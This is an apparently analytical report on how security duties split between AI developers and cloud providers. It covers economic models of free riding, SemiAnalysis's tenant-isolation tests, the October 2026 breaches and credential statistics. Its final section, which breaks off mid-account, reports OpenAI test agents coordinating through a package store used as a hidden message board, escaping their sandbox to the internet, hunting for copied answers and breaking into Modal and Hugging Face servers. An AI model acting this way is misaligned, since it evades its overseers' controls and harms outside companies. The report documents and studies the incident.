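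Varian assumes that each party weighs the benefit it gets from a working system against the cost of its own effort. Under total effort or best shot, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. A company with a lot to lose may therefore do the work even though another could do it more cheaply. Under weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by putting in more effort than that party does.

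The provider could easily have the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer $1 billion and the provider $50 million in lost business. If protection costs them about the same, the provider will stop spending much sooner, and the developer will then have little reason to spend more on its own security.

However, a provider with many tenants has a further incentive to invest in security. A guard or a hypervisor patch protects all of them, so the provider can weigh its cost against the business it would lose from every tenant. The economies of scale that Heim and colleagues mention therefore give the provider good reason to pay for whatever most tenants need, but much less reason to pay for a measure that a single AI developer needs, such as a ban on electronic devices near its weights. That may be why a provider's standard security is decent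 against opportunists but inadequate against experts, although Heim and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less when the lowest contribution determines the outcome (weakest link) than when contributions add up, and more when the highest contribution determines it (best shot). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. People free ride less when their own failure would ruin the outcome. This is an advantage when an attacker can get in through either the developer or the provider, because neither can expect the other to cover for it. Two layers of defence, where the attacker must get past both, are technically safer but give each company more temptation to do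 less.

In weakest-link problems, the danger is instead that both parties may settle at a low level of security. If the provider does little, the developer has no reason to do more, and vice versa. Varian shows that they can avoid this if one party moves first and the other can see what it has done. The first party then has no reason to choose less than the highest level that both would be willing to match. A provider could move first by showing a prospective customer credible evidence of its security before the customer designs its own.

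Adding parties also raises the risk. Varian finds that when parties' security costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because there is a greater chance that at least one has very high costs. The either-route formula gives a similar result even if every company is equally careful. A developer and one provider, each with a failure rate of 0.10, have a 0.81 chance of keeping the weights safe. If the developer copies the weights to five such providers, the chance falls to 0.53.

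### Tenants who depend on each other

One tenant's security can also depend on another's. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies firms, starting with airlines, whose risk depends partly on what other firms do. When the firms are identical, the situation is often stable either when all of them pay for protection or when none do. A firm's incentive to pay can also nearly disappear as more of the others go unprotected.

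In an invented example, two tenants share a hypervisor, and each would lose $100 million in a breach, a loss it can suffer only once. Protection costs each tenant $35 million and removes a 40 percent chance of a direct breach, but it does not remove the 30 percent chance of an attack through an unprotected neighbour. If the neighbour is protected, paying is worthwhile, because $35 million removes an expected loss of $40 million. If the neighbour is unprotected, the total expected cost is $65 million for a tenant that pays and $58 million for one that does not. Both tenants would be better off if both paid, but neither wants to be the only one. The provider can solve this problem by imposing a minimum standard on every tenant or by isolating them better, neither of which a tenant can do.

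Kamhoua and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result for public clouds. In their model, an attacker chooses between two tenants, each of which either invests in security or does not. The tenant with less to lose can correctly reason that the attacker will prefer the larger target, so investing would be pointless. The larger tenant invests more often, but there is no equilibrium in which all tenants fully invest. An AI developer with valuable weights would be the larger tenant, exposed to attacks through other tenants who have little reason to protect themselves. The model also assumes that the provider has blocked every direct attack on the hypervisor, so the danger comes entirely from other tenants. RAND's rule against shared hardware, which applies from SL3 upwards, requires renting whole machines, which removes this danger but costs more.

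Hui and colleagues calculated how much a customer undervalues its own security in such a network. Suppose a breach of one customer causes each of the others a fraction e of the loss it would suffer from a breach of its own system. With m customers, the whole group benefits 1 + e(m − 1) times as much from one customer's effort as that customer does. If there are 101 customers and e is 1 percent, the group gains twice as much as the customer does, and the customer will ignore the half that goes to others. A provider that had to compensate every customer in full would take the other customers' losses into account.

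Organisations can also overinvest in security. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models organisations that share sensitive information. In the model, they always invest too little if attacks are random. If attackers instead go after the least protected target, each organisation has a reason to avoid being that target, and together they can spend more than is socially useful. This happens when they depend on each other only slightly. As they share more information and the stakes rise, they underinvest instead.

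Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Managing cloud security in the presence of strategic hacker and joint responsibility*, also found that a cloud provider and its customer could each invest too much or too little in security. In their model, the hacker's effort rises and then falls as the service moves from rented infrastructure to finished software, and this leads the two companies to free ride on each other. These results describe imaginary companies that calculate perfectly, so they can identify incentives but cannot establish how much any actual provider underspends.

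### When each side bears only part of the loss

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost. It is called double moral hazard when both parties affect the outcome and neither can observe the other's care. Cooper and Ross studied it in sales of goods, where a product's performance depends on both the buyer and the seller (*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, 1985). The buyer cannot readily see the product's quality (Cooper and Ross, *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, 1988), and the seller cannot see how carefully the buyer uses it.

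A developer is much like the buyer, in that it cannot watch the provider's technicians, and the provider cannot check whether anyone at the developer has left a password in a document. A refund for breaches does not solve this problem. If the provider must pay the developer's whole loss, the developer has little reason to be careful, and if it pays nothing, the provider has little reason to be careful beyond protecting its reputation. Any fixed split in between gives both companies less than the full incentive to be careful.

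Hui and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for the case where either company can lose the weights, assuming that the cost of effort rises with its cube. The best fixed refund is then half the loss, even if one company is much better at security than the other. Each company makes half the effort that would be best for the two together. Because protection in this case is the product of the two efforts, it falls to a quarter of its best level, and the companies lose half of the net benefit of working together. Different cost assumptions would change these fractions, but moderate shortfalls at both companies would still multiply into a large one.

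A provider with many tenants has the same problem in every contract. In *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) showed that ordinary refund contracts between a security provider and one client cannot solve it, and that spillover benefits between clients can make it worse. They propose linking several clients' payments, while Hui and colleagues prefer to make compensation depend on the client's own care.

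### The case for doing less twice

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. It argues that properly designed secure systems are "never built as a chain" but are over-engineered, like planes and bridges, so that one failure does not bring them down. This is a fair objection to treating every security failure as fatal, and it describes the both-layers case well.

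In that case, a strong outer layer can justify a lighter inner one. Hui and colleagues give the example of a company that pays for email filtering and also installs antivirus software. The software is worth less than it would be alone, because the filter has already removed most malicious messages. Similarly, a developer that encrypts its drives properly and keeps the keys elsewhere can reasonably spend less on supervised destruction of old drives.

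The value of strengthening one layer when the other is already strong depends on the stakes. If the provider's layer fails only 1 percent of the time, a developer that halves its own failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent lowers the chance that both layers fail by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction is worth $500 to a developer protecting $1 million, which should probably spend the money on something else. If the developer is protecting weights worth $1 billion, the same reduction is worth $500,000, which could pay for a good deal of duplicate security.

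Duplicated controls also make it less clear who is responsible. When a company hires outsiders to look for flaws in its software under an ordinary refund contract, Hui and colleagues expect its own testers to put in less effort because they count on the outsiders to find the flaws. The outsiders also put in less effort, because they do not bear the full cost of missing a flaw. Two teams may then find fewer flaws than one team that knew it was solely responsible. The Coalition for Secure AI's rule that each activity must have one accountable party is a sensible protection against this, and it allows a second layer of controls as long as each layer has its own named owner.

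None of this helps against an attack that meets only one company's defences. A provider cannot make up for a developer's weak logins by hiring more guards, because an attacker who has a login doesn't need to enter the building. The comparison with planes is also less reassuring for two companies than for one, because an aircraft manufacturer designs the whole plane and can test whether it flies with an engine switched off. A developer and its provider can do something similar only if they agree to test their defences together and share enough information to learn which attacks have to get through both.

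## How can a provider's failure expose a careful developer?

A developer with well-trained staff and strong logins still runs its models on machines that another company has set up. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, spent four months of 2026 testing how well AI clouds separate customers on such machines. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers saw information about banks, telecoms companies and AI labs that rented from the same providers. At one provider, the testers could run commands inside another customer's environment.

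### How SemiAnalysis tested the clouds

The tests ran from April to July and covered in depth 32 clusters that 25 providers had supplied for ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of AI clouds. The team worked mainly as a customer would, logging in and comparing the installed software with the oldest versions free of known flaws. It also checked how each provider had set up its networks, storage and monitoring, and interviewed providers and their customers about design choices that a tenant cannot see.

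The team used only weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years, and did not look for new ones. It told each provider what it had found and how to fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. Before each deadline, SemiAnalysis either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself. When a provider was slow or hostile, the firm informed the provider's customers and investors, which it says always produced a good outcome.

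Nanos and colleagues distinguish a simple mistake from a bad design, in which a single mistake is enough to expose one tenant's data to another. A bad design gives a thief a way to reach the weights that bypasses the developer's defences.

### What the exposed tenant could have done

The table covers seven failures from the viewpoint of the tenant whose data was at risk. The entries are judgements based on how each failure works, and they assume the tenant had done its share of the security work properly.

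| Provider's failure | Could the tenant detect it? | Could the tenant limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Containers as the only barrier | It could check beforehand whether it shares a machine, but it could not see a break-in | Yes, by renting whole machines or at least its own virtual machine |
| Open management network | Sometimes, by checking whether it can reach other tenants' controllers | Hardly at all |
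| Misconfigured network keys | Yes, by listing the machines visible from its own servers | Partly, by keeping weights off the cluster until the provider fixes the keys |
| Monitoring token that reads every tenant's data | No | Only by avoiding revealing names for projects and folders |
| Outdated software on shared machines | Partly, from version numbers | Partly, by updating its own software or leaving |
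| Network card altered by an earlier tenant | Hardly at all | Partly, by encrypting traffic before it reaches the card |
| Compromised model host | Rarely | Yes, by withholding secrets and restricting what its agents may run |

A tenant can find some of these gaps by checking whether it can see its neighbours, because if it can, they can usually see it too. But a tenant that sees no neighbours may still be visible to one of them if the provider has given that neighbour too much access.

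#### Containers

A flaw made public in 2025 in Nvidia's software for running containers lets a malicious container take control of the machine it runs on. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but at several providers SemiAnalysis's test container still escaped and gained full control of the virtual machine it ran in. The team did not try to break through the barrier between that virtual machine and the rest of the server.

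This attack alone would therefore not have exposed a tenant in a separate virtual machine, but a tenant in another container on the same machine could have lost everything it held in memory, including decrypted weights. That tenant's own logs would not have recorded the intruder, who would have been working at a level below the container. The tenant's main chance to protect itself comes earlier, when it decides whether to pay for a machine of its own.

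#### Management networks

Every server has a management controller, in effect a small second computer that lets technicians restart or reinstall the server remotely. These controllers have their own network, which no tenant should be able to reach. SemiAnalysis reports that open management networks were one way it saw metadata about other tenants, meaning information about their machines and accounts rather than the contents of their files.

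An attacker who took over a management controller would operate below the victim's operating system. The victim might notice an unexplained restart but could not close the management network, which belongs to the provider. A tenant that finds it can reach other tenants' controllers should probably move its model weights elsewhere before reporting the problem.

#### Network keys

Training clusters often connect their servers through InfiniBand, a fast internal network that separates tenants with partition keys. Two machines can see each other only if they hold the same key. One provider gave its tenant a separate key but left the default key active, so the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints on the shared network. Some of the names identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to remove the default key.

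At another provider, the testers' four servers could not contact one another over InfiniBand, but they could find 80 machines on the network. The provider replied that it had rushed to hand over the machines and had not finished commissioning the cluster. Both failures were easy to detect. The testers used only standard diagnostic software, which one of the providers had already installed.

Detecting the problem does not let the tenant fix the keys, but the tenant can then refuse to load anything valuable. The same rushed cluster had a separate weakness. A single key belonging to the provider gave full access to every server without a password, so anyone who stole it could have entered them all. A tenant with control of the operating system could have removed this weakness.

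#### Monitoring

Providers usually give each tenant a dashboard showing how its machines are performing. One provider's dashboard mistakenly showed the testers a second tenant's machine. After reporting this, they found that the token their dashboard used could fetch every tenant's logs and measurements, because the provider separated tenants only in what the dashboard displayed. The tenants included banks, research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

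The exposed data included how busy the chips were, how full each folder was, the names of projects and the number of requests to AI models. A competitor could use this data to learn how heavily a developer trains and serves its models, and a thief could use it to choose which machines to target, even though it included no copies of the models. This is the clearest case in which the exposed tenants could do nothing, because the provider collected the data and issued the token, and no tenant could see who was requesting its records.

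#### Outdated software on shared machines

SemiAnalysis's most serious finding involved a provider that had made several ordinary errors. The provider used Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many machines, together with vCluster, which gives each tenant its own Kubernetes controls. The tenants still shared the same machines. The software was more than two years out of date, the rules meant to block traffic between tenants did not work properly, and a management service on every machine was reachable from the public internet.

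These errors opened three possible ways into another tenant's environment. The testers built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon and tried it on a second account the provider had created for them. An individual professional hacker, the kind of attacker RAND's SL2 is meant to stop, could have carried out this attack. Strong logins and encrypted storage would not have protected a tenant whose model was running at the time.

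That neighbour had some warning signs. Tenants could see the names of other tenants' workspaces, and SemiAnalysis offers a free program that checks a cluster for outdated software in a few minutes. But a tenant cannot update software that the provider runs for everyone, and the provider updated it only after repeated reminders over a few months.

### Tampering that outlasts a reinstallation

When one customer leaves a server, the provider normally reinstalls the operating system before the next arrives, but this may not reset the network card. Many AI servers contain Nvidia's BlueField card, which has its own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use it to direct traffic and enforce the firewall between customers, so no customer should be able to control it.

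By default, however, the card accepts commands from whoever administers the server. That is an employee in a company's own data centre, but the tenant on a bare-metal server. In early checks at only a handful of providers, SemiAnalysis found at least one server from which a tenant could reach the card's internal computer. Such a tenant might be able to rewrite the rules that confine it. The tenant could also leave altered software on the card, because reinstalling the server's operating system does not reinstall the card's.

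The next customer would then receive a server that looks clean but whose traffic passes through a card that a stranger has modified. The customer's own precautions start too late to prevent the tampering, and ordinary security software on the server does not examine the card. Encrypting traffic before it leaves the server would stop the card from reading it, but the card could still block or redirect it. Only the provider can fully fix the problem, by reinstalling the card's software between customers and switching the card to a mode that shuts out the server's administrator.

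SemiAnalysis reports that a card was accessible, but it reports no case of anyone altering one. The risk still deserves attention from developers of leading models because they favour bare metal, where tenants have the most control over the hardware.

### A model host that alters its answers

A growing number of neoclouds sell access to AI models from the same machines they rent out. SemiAnalysis's neighbours on the badly configured vCluster system included a prominent company that served open models to the public, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many model hosts. An intruder on that system could have read the users' prompts. According to Nanos and colleagues, an intruder who controlled the infrastructure might also have been able to change the answers.

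A false answer does limited harm to a person who reads it sceptically, but an AI agent may act on it. The model's reply can contain a command to run on a programmer's computer or a link to software to install, and some users let their agents carry out such steps without asking. The intruder would then have moved from the model host to the customer's own machines, which may hold passwords and source code and give access to other systems.

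Encrypting the connection between the customer and the host does not prevent this, because the intruder changes the answer before the host encrypts it. The customer would see a valid reply from the company it had chosen. The customer can limit the damage by running agents in a closed environment without valuable credentials and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These precautions also help against a faulty model, so a developer can justify them without knowing how likely a compromised host is.

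### How much the tests establish

SemiAnalysis sells research about the companies it tests, and an article about alarming failures helps advertise that research and its ratings. The article names few of the providers, so outsiders cannot check most of the findings. SemiAnalysis also did not choose the 25 providers at random. A provider that lends a cluster to a reviewer may be more confident than average, or it may lend something unfinished, like the provider that rushed its commissioning. The article's title refers to most neoclouds, but several of the worst findings come from a single provider each. They show that these failures happen at companies with important customers, but not how often.

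Other details make the findings more credible. The version checks are repeatable, and the team demonstrated its worst finding between two accounts it controlled. Providers fixed what the team reported, and their objections were mostly about presentation or circumstances. One provider's marketing team, for example, twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints, arguing that it could hurt the brand and that engineers had corrected the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test to November 2025. That complaint may concern the network with 532 hostnames. If so, the best-known number in the article predates the 2026 tests.

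The company behind vCluster gave the most detailed reply. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), it accepts the account of what went wrong and blames the provider for ignoring its documentation. It says that its "Shared Nodes" option suits departments of one company, and that a cloud with outside customers should use "Private Nodes", which give each tenant its own machines. SemiAnalysis had contacted vCluster before publishing, and vCluster helped the provider change its design. Its reply therefore usefully corroborates the failure, although the company sells products built around the option it recommends.

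The reply shows how a provider can make this error without being unusually careless. vCluster began in 2021 as a tool for large companies' internal use, and Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025. According to the reply, many providers understand that tenants need separate controls but think software rules can keep tenants' work apart on shared machines. Even separate machines are not enough unless the provider also separates their networks.

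### The breaches of October 2026

SemiAnalysis's testers stopped before doing harm. A few months later, criminals broke into several AI infrastructure companies, and the customers' notices make it possible to trace the damage. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work for the cloud security company Wiz, counted nine such companies that disclosed incidents in October and added three more in early November. They found no single flaw behind the attacks, but in all the public reports the intruders were looking for stored credentials, especially ones that gave access to AI models.

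#### Fireworks

Fireworks AI is a managed model host that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and rents machines from other companies. On 6 October it found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company has not explained how the outsider got them.

Fireworks suffered a second intrusion on 24 October, this time through a supplier. The day before, an intruder had attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and then used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customers' data (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims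 Journal, 2026). Fireworks has not named the cloud company, so outsiders cannot judge whether Fireworks could have prevented the second intrusion.

Fireworks' first bulletin, as David summarises it, reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November the company revised this, saying that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. The provider's failure had therefore exposed at least parts of customers' models, although Fireworks did not say how much was missing. Fireworks found no effect on its main service for running models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

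Three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. None of the public statements confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

- **Uber** had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. On 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks told Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection. Notices in three US states list about 7,870 people, but Uber has given no total.
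- **Notion**, which makes workplace software, had sent Fireworks transcripts of customers' AI chats for analysis. The breach affected fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces.
- **Cursor**, which makes an AI coding tool, had issued Fireworks an access key. An attacker obtained the key and opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agents, some of which contained working credentials.

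Uber's case resembles the stolen developer login, with the roles reversed. Uber's systems accepted a valid credential that Uber had given to Fireworks, so there was no wrong password or bypassed security control to detect. Uber could have limited the loss by giving Fireworks less data. If the intruder was working from elsewhere, accepting the credential only from Fireworks' usual machines could also have helped.

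Notion had taken one effective precaution. Its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that, for the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts carried no label identifying the author or the workspace. But Notion depended on Fireworks to find out what had happened. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that an intruder had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks the day after. It did not learn until 6 November that customers' data might be involved. The deletion could protect against a new intrusion but could not retrieve anything the intruder had already copied.

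On 29 October the attacker used a credential from Cursor's exposed records to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copies stayed available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Cursor acknowledges in *An update on our recent security incident* that the case involved data it stored, credentials it issued and systems it ran. Fireworks exposed the first key, but Cursor could have removed the other credentials from its records before anyone stole them. Anthropic had no part in either failure, but the attacker still used its product's name to reach programmers.

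#### Stolen keys at other providers

Lightning AI, which offers tools and computing power for building models, disclosed its incident on 15 October and attributed it to stolen access credentials, as Fireworks did. Whether customers could have protected themselves depends on what the credentials gave access to. The case of Railway, a cloud company, is clearer. Attackers used an unknown flaw in its build systems to steal customers' AI keys, and unauthorised use came to about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Customers could not have fixed a flaw that nobody had told them about, but a spending cap on each key might have reduced the bill.

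Read and McCarthy traced two stolen keys to one of the compromised companies and tracked their use. Thieves tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. For several days they made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. Then, over 30 hours, they used one key to make about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon's Bedrock before someone shut off its access.

The keys' owners could have noticed the theft, because the keys had mostly been used from the provider's machines until then, and the thieves' first call came from a home internet address. A rule that accepted the keys only from the provider's addresses would have blocked that call, and an alert about it would have given the owners several days to replace the keys. Neither measure could have prevented the theft, and both would have failed if the thieves had sent their calls from the provider's machines.

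Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, link the attacks to Anthropic's efforts to stop outsiders from copying its models' abilities. They think these efforts made neoclouds and model hosts more attractive targets. If so, a developer's better security has moved some of the danger to less secure companies in the same market.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

The simple errors that SemiAnalysis found are less likely at a hyperscaler, which has spent many years separating hostile customers from one another. Amazon and Microsoft build dedicated hardware to enforce that separation. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also publish terms for outsiders who report flaws, and Microsoft and Google offer top rewards of six figures. SemiAnalysis knows of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Most others provide only a contact address.

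The difference comes partly from age and attention, and a neocloud can close it. CoreWeave once used software rules to separate tenants on shared machines, which SemiAnalysis criticised in March 2025. *CoreWeave*, a later review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, called the company the only neocloud with a "hyperscaler mentality". By then CoreWeave gave each customer separate machines. It restarted each server in a clean state before passing it on, blocked the server's own software from reaching the management controller, and checked signed evidence of the firmware. It could also charge roughly 10 to 15 percent more per chip-hour than its direct competitors, which the review attributes to the whole service, not security alone.

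The same review also reports complaints that CoreWeave's strict security disabled common tools for managing programs and measuring performance, which led some users to improvise ways of keeping their programs running. If a provider makes its machines too inconvenient to use, a developer's staff may resort to workarounds that neither company monitors.

Hyperscalers also fail basic checks. In the 2026 tests, Microsoft's Azure had an Nvidia driver older than the minimum SemiAnalysis recommends, although it passed four version checks that one unnamed, low-rated provider failed. When a hyperscaler's central systems fail, the damage can reach many careful customers at once.

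A failure at Microsoft exposed its customers in 2023, when intruders linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys. They used it to forge the tokens by which Microsoft's email cloud recognises people who have already logged in, and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. Strong passwords did not help the victims, because a forged token skips the login. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Customers without those logs had little chance of detecting it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. By then, Microsoft had still not established how the intruders got the key.

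Choosing a hyperscaler therefore lowers the chance that another customer will reach a developer's systems through an open network, but it leaves the developer dependent on a few central systems that it cannot inspect. No public data allow a fair comparison of the overall risk. SemiAnalysis tested mostly neoclouds, and failures at large companies attract more investigation than failures at small ones.

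### Why frontier developers take bare metal

Developers of the most advanced models can avoid several of these failures by renting whole servers. Nanos and colleagues report that these developers rent bare-metal clusters, generally give the neocloud's staff only read access, and insist on zero-trust policies, under which a system checks every request regardless of its source. The developers also run their own Kubernetes, so they don't depend on the provider to update that software.

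Restricting what a neocloud's staff can do protects against stolen staff credentials as well as dishonest employees. If staff can read a server's temperature and error reports but cannot change its software, a thief who steals their login can do no more than they can. The restrictions also need to block read access to the folder that holds the checkpoints, because that access would be enough to steal the model.

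A developer that rents bare-metal servers can still be exposed through the shared network, the management controllers and the network cards. Even a developer that rents an entire data centre has reason to keep groups of users apart, since interns, contractors and academic partners may all work on the same hardware.

Restricting the provider's access also makes repairs harder, since large clusters break often and the provider's engineers know the hardware best. As a compromise, CoreWeave requires its engineers to get the customer's approval for privileged access and records what they type. The developer can then, for example, give an engineer access to a failing server for an hour and read the record afterwards, unless a thief has also taken over the recording system.

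## How can a developer's failure defeat a careful provider?

A provider's systems carry out any request that the developer's accounts and settings permit, because that is the service the developer pays for. Thieves have long exploited this. In July 2026, the danger came from a developer's own AI agents, which escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's servers.

### Four ordinary routes

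The simplest route is a leaked credential, which lets a thief log in as one of the developer's engineers. An engineer may have pasted an access key into shared code, or malware on a home computer may have copied a saved password. Even a large download of checkpoints may not look suspicious to the provider, because automated jobs move terabytes at night.

Sometimes a developer leaves storage or a database open to the internet, so a thief needs no credential. Cloud services allow this because customers use the same setting to publish websites and free datasets. The provider can make data private by default and warn customers who change the setting, but it can't be sure that a particular customer changed it by mistake.

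Unpatched tenant software is a third route. An attacker who exploits an old flaw in the tenant's web application can run commands under that application's identity, with whatever access the developer gave it. The hypervisor still isolates the machine from its neighbours, but it doesn't protect the data inside from this attack.

Excessive permissions increase how much an intruder can reach. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers, while sharing some open-source training data, had published a link that gave access to their entire storage account. The link exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, and let anyone who used it alter or delete files. Microsoft was both customer and provider in this case, and its cloud granted the access its researchers had configured.

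### An open database and 165 exposed customers

Wiz also found the best-known case at an AI developer. In January 2025 its researchers searched the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had just become popular, and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured it within an hour of Wiz's warning, but Wiz's technology chief thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find.

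The largest cloud case of this kind happened in 2024 at Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data. Criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had collected from employees' and contractors' computers, in some cases as early as 2020. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, helped notify about 165 organisations that might have been exposed. The criminals stole data from Ticketmaster and took call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. At least 79.7 percent of the accounts the criminals used had previously leaked credentials. The affected accounts did not require a second proof of identity, and many still accepted passwords stolen years earlier.

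The customers were mostly responsible, but Snowflake had chosen to make the second proof optional. It did not give customers' administrators a way to require it of every user until July 2024, after the thefts. Snowflake later made the second proof the default for new accounts. It could not have protected the stolen passwords, but it could have made them much less useful by requiring the second proof earlier.

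### What the statistics count

Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons* reports show that the leading cause of the cloud intrusions it studied changed during 2025. In the first half of the year, weak or missing credentials accounted for 47 percent of intrusions and misconfiguration for 29 percent, according to the mid-2025 edition. In the second half, flaws in third-party software that customers ran themselves accounted for 44.5 percent, up from about 3 percent, while weak or missing credentials fell to about 27 percent, according to the early 2026 edition.

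Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* draws on cases its investigators handled. It attributes 39 percent of the cloud intrusions in 2024 to phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving access, and 35 percent to stolen credentials. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches of every kind, in the cloud or not. It attributes 22 percent to credential abuse and 20 percent to software flaws. It also found that 30 percent involved a third party, twice the share of the year before.

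In all of these reports, intruders mostly enter through things the customer manages, but this does not establish that customers are to blame in the same proportion. Google sells cloud services, owns Mandiant and agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz, so much of this evidence comes from a company with an interest in who is blamed. The reports also cover only intrusions that somebody detected and investigated. A customer can find a stranger's login in its own records but is unlikely to discover that a provider's technician copied its data, so thefts by provider insiders are probably undercounted.

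The categories describe how an intruder got in, not who could most easily have prevented it. For example, an account without a second proof of identity counts as a weak credential even if the provider left that protection off by default. A category's share can also fall while its number of cases rises. If credentials cause 47 of 100 intrusions in one period and 54 of 200 in the next, their share drops from 47 to 27 percent despite seven more cases.

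Gartner, a research company, forecast in 2019 that 99 percent of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. People in the industry still quote this prediction, but nobody has measured anything like it. None of these reports gives separate figures for AI developers.

### How OpenAI's test agents got out

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and OpenAI is one of its customers. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production servers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the system was its own. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the fullest chronology.

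OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with attacks, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent (a model that operates a computer over many steps) worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection.

The agents still had to install ordinary software. OpenAI let them fetch it from its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. This copy could download new packages from the internet, and many sandboxes used it with the same login. Artifactory was therefore both a possible way out of the sandbox and a place where agents meant to work separately could leave files for each other.

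Both had failed by the end of May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory, the package store, asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

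Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged this. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task by the intended method looked for a copy of the answer elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many of them already had the correct answer but had read online that the grader would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

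#### Three missed chances

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem well before July. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

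The third chance came when the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked credentials, and rebuilt it without the shared login. However, the leaders of that response did not know how the agents had been using the message board. They treated the flaws as the problem and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a day agents were on the internet again, and they soon had a new message board.

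#### Through Modal to Hugging Face

Modal is a cloud company that runs customers' programs on its machines. One customer had used it to host an application for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. According to Modal, the application ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. On 9 July an OpenAI agent found the application and took control of its container. The agent did not find the answers there, but it could now work from a computer outside OpenAI.

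Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI agrees in its report. The intruder stayed inside that customer's container and reached no other customer. Although Modal's isolation worked, the intruder still used Modal's machines as a base for attacking a third company.

The agents also collected credentials that people had left in public. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On Saturday 11 July, agents used flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to obtain secrets from a production server, and later to run their own commands on it. They expanded one such foothold into administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

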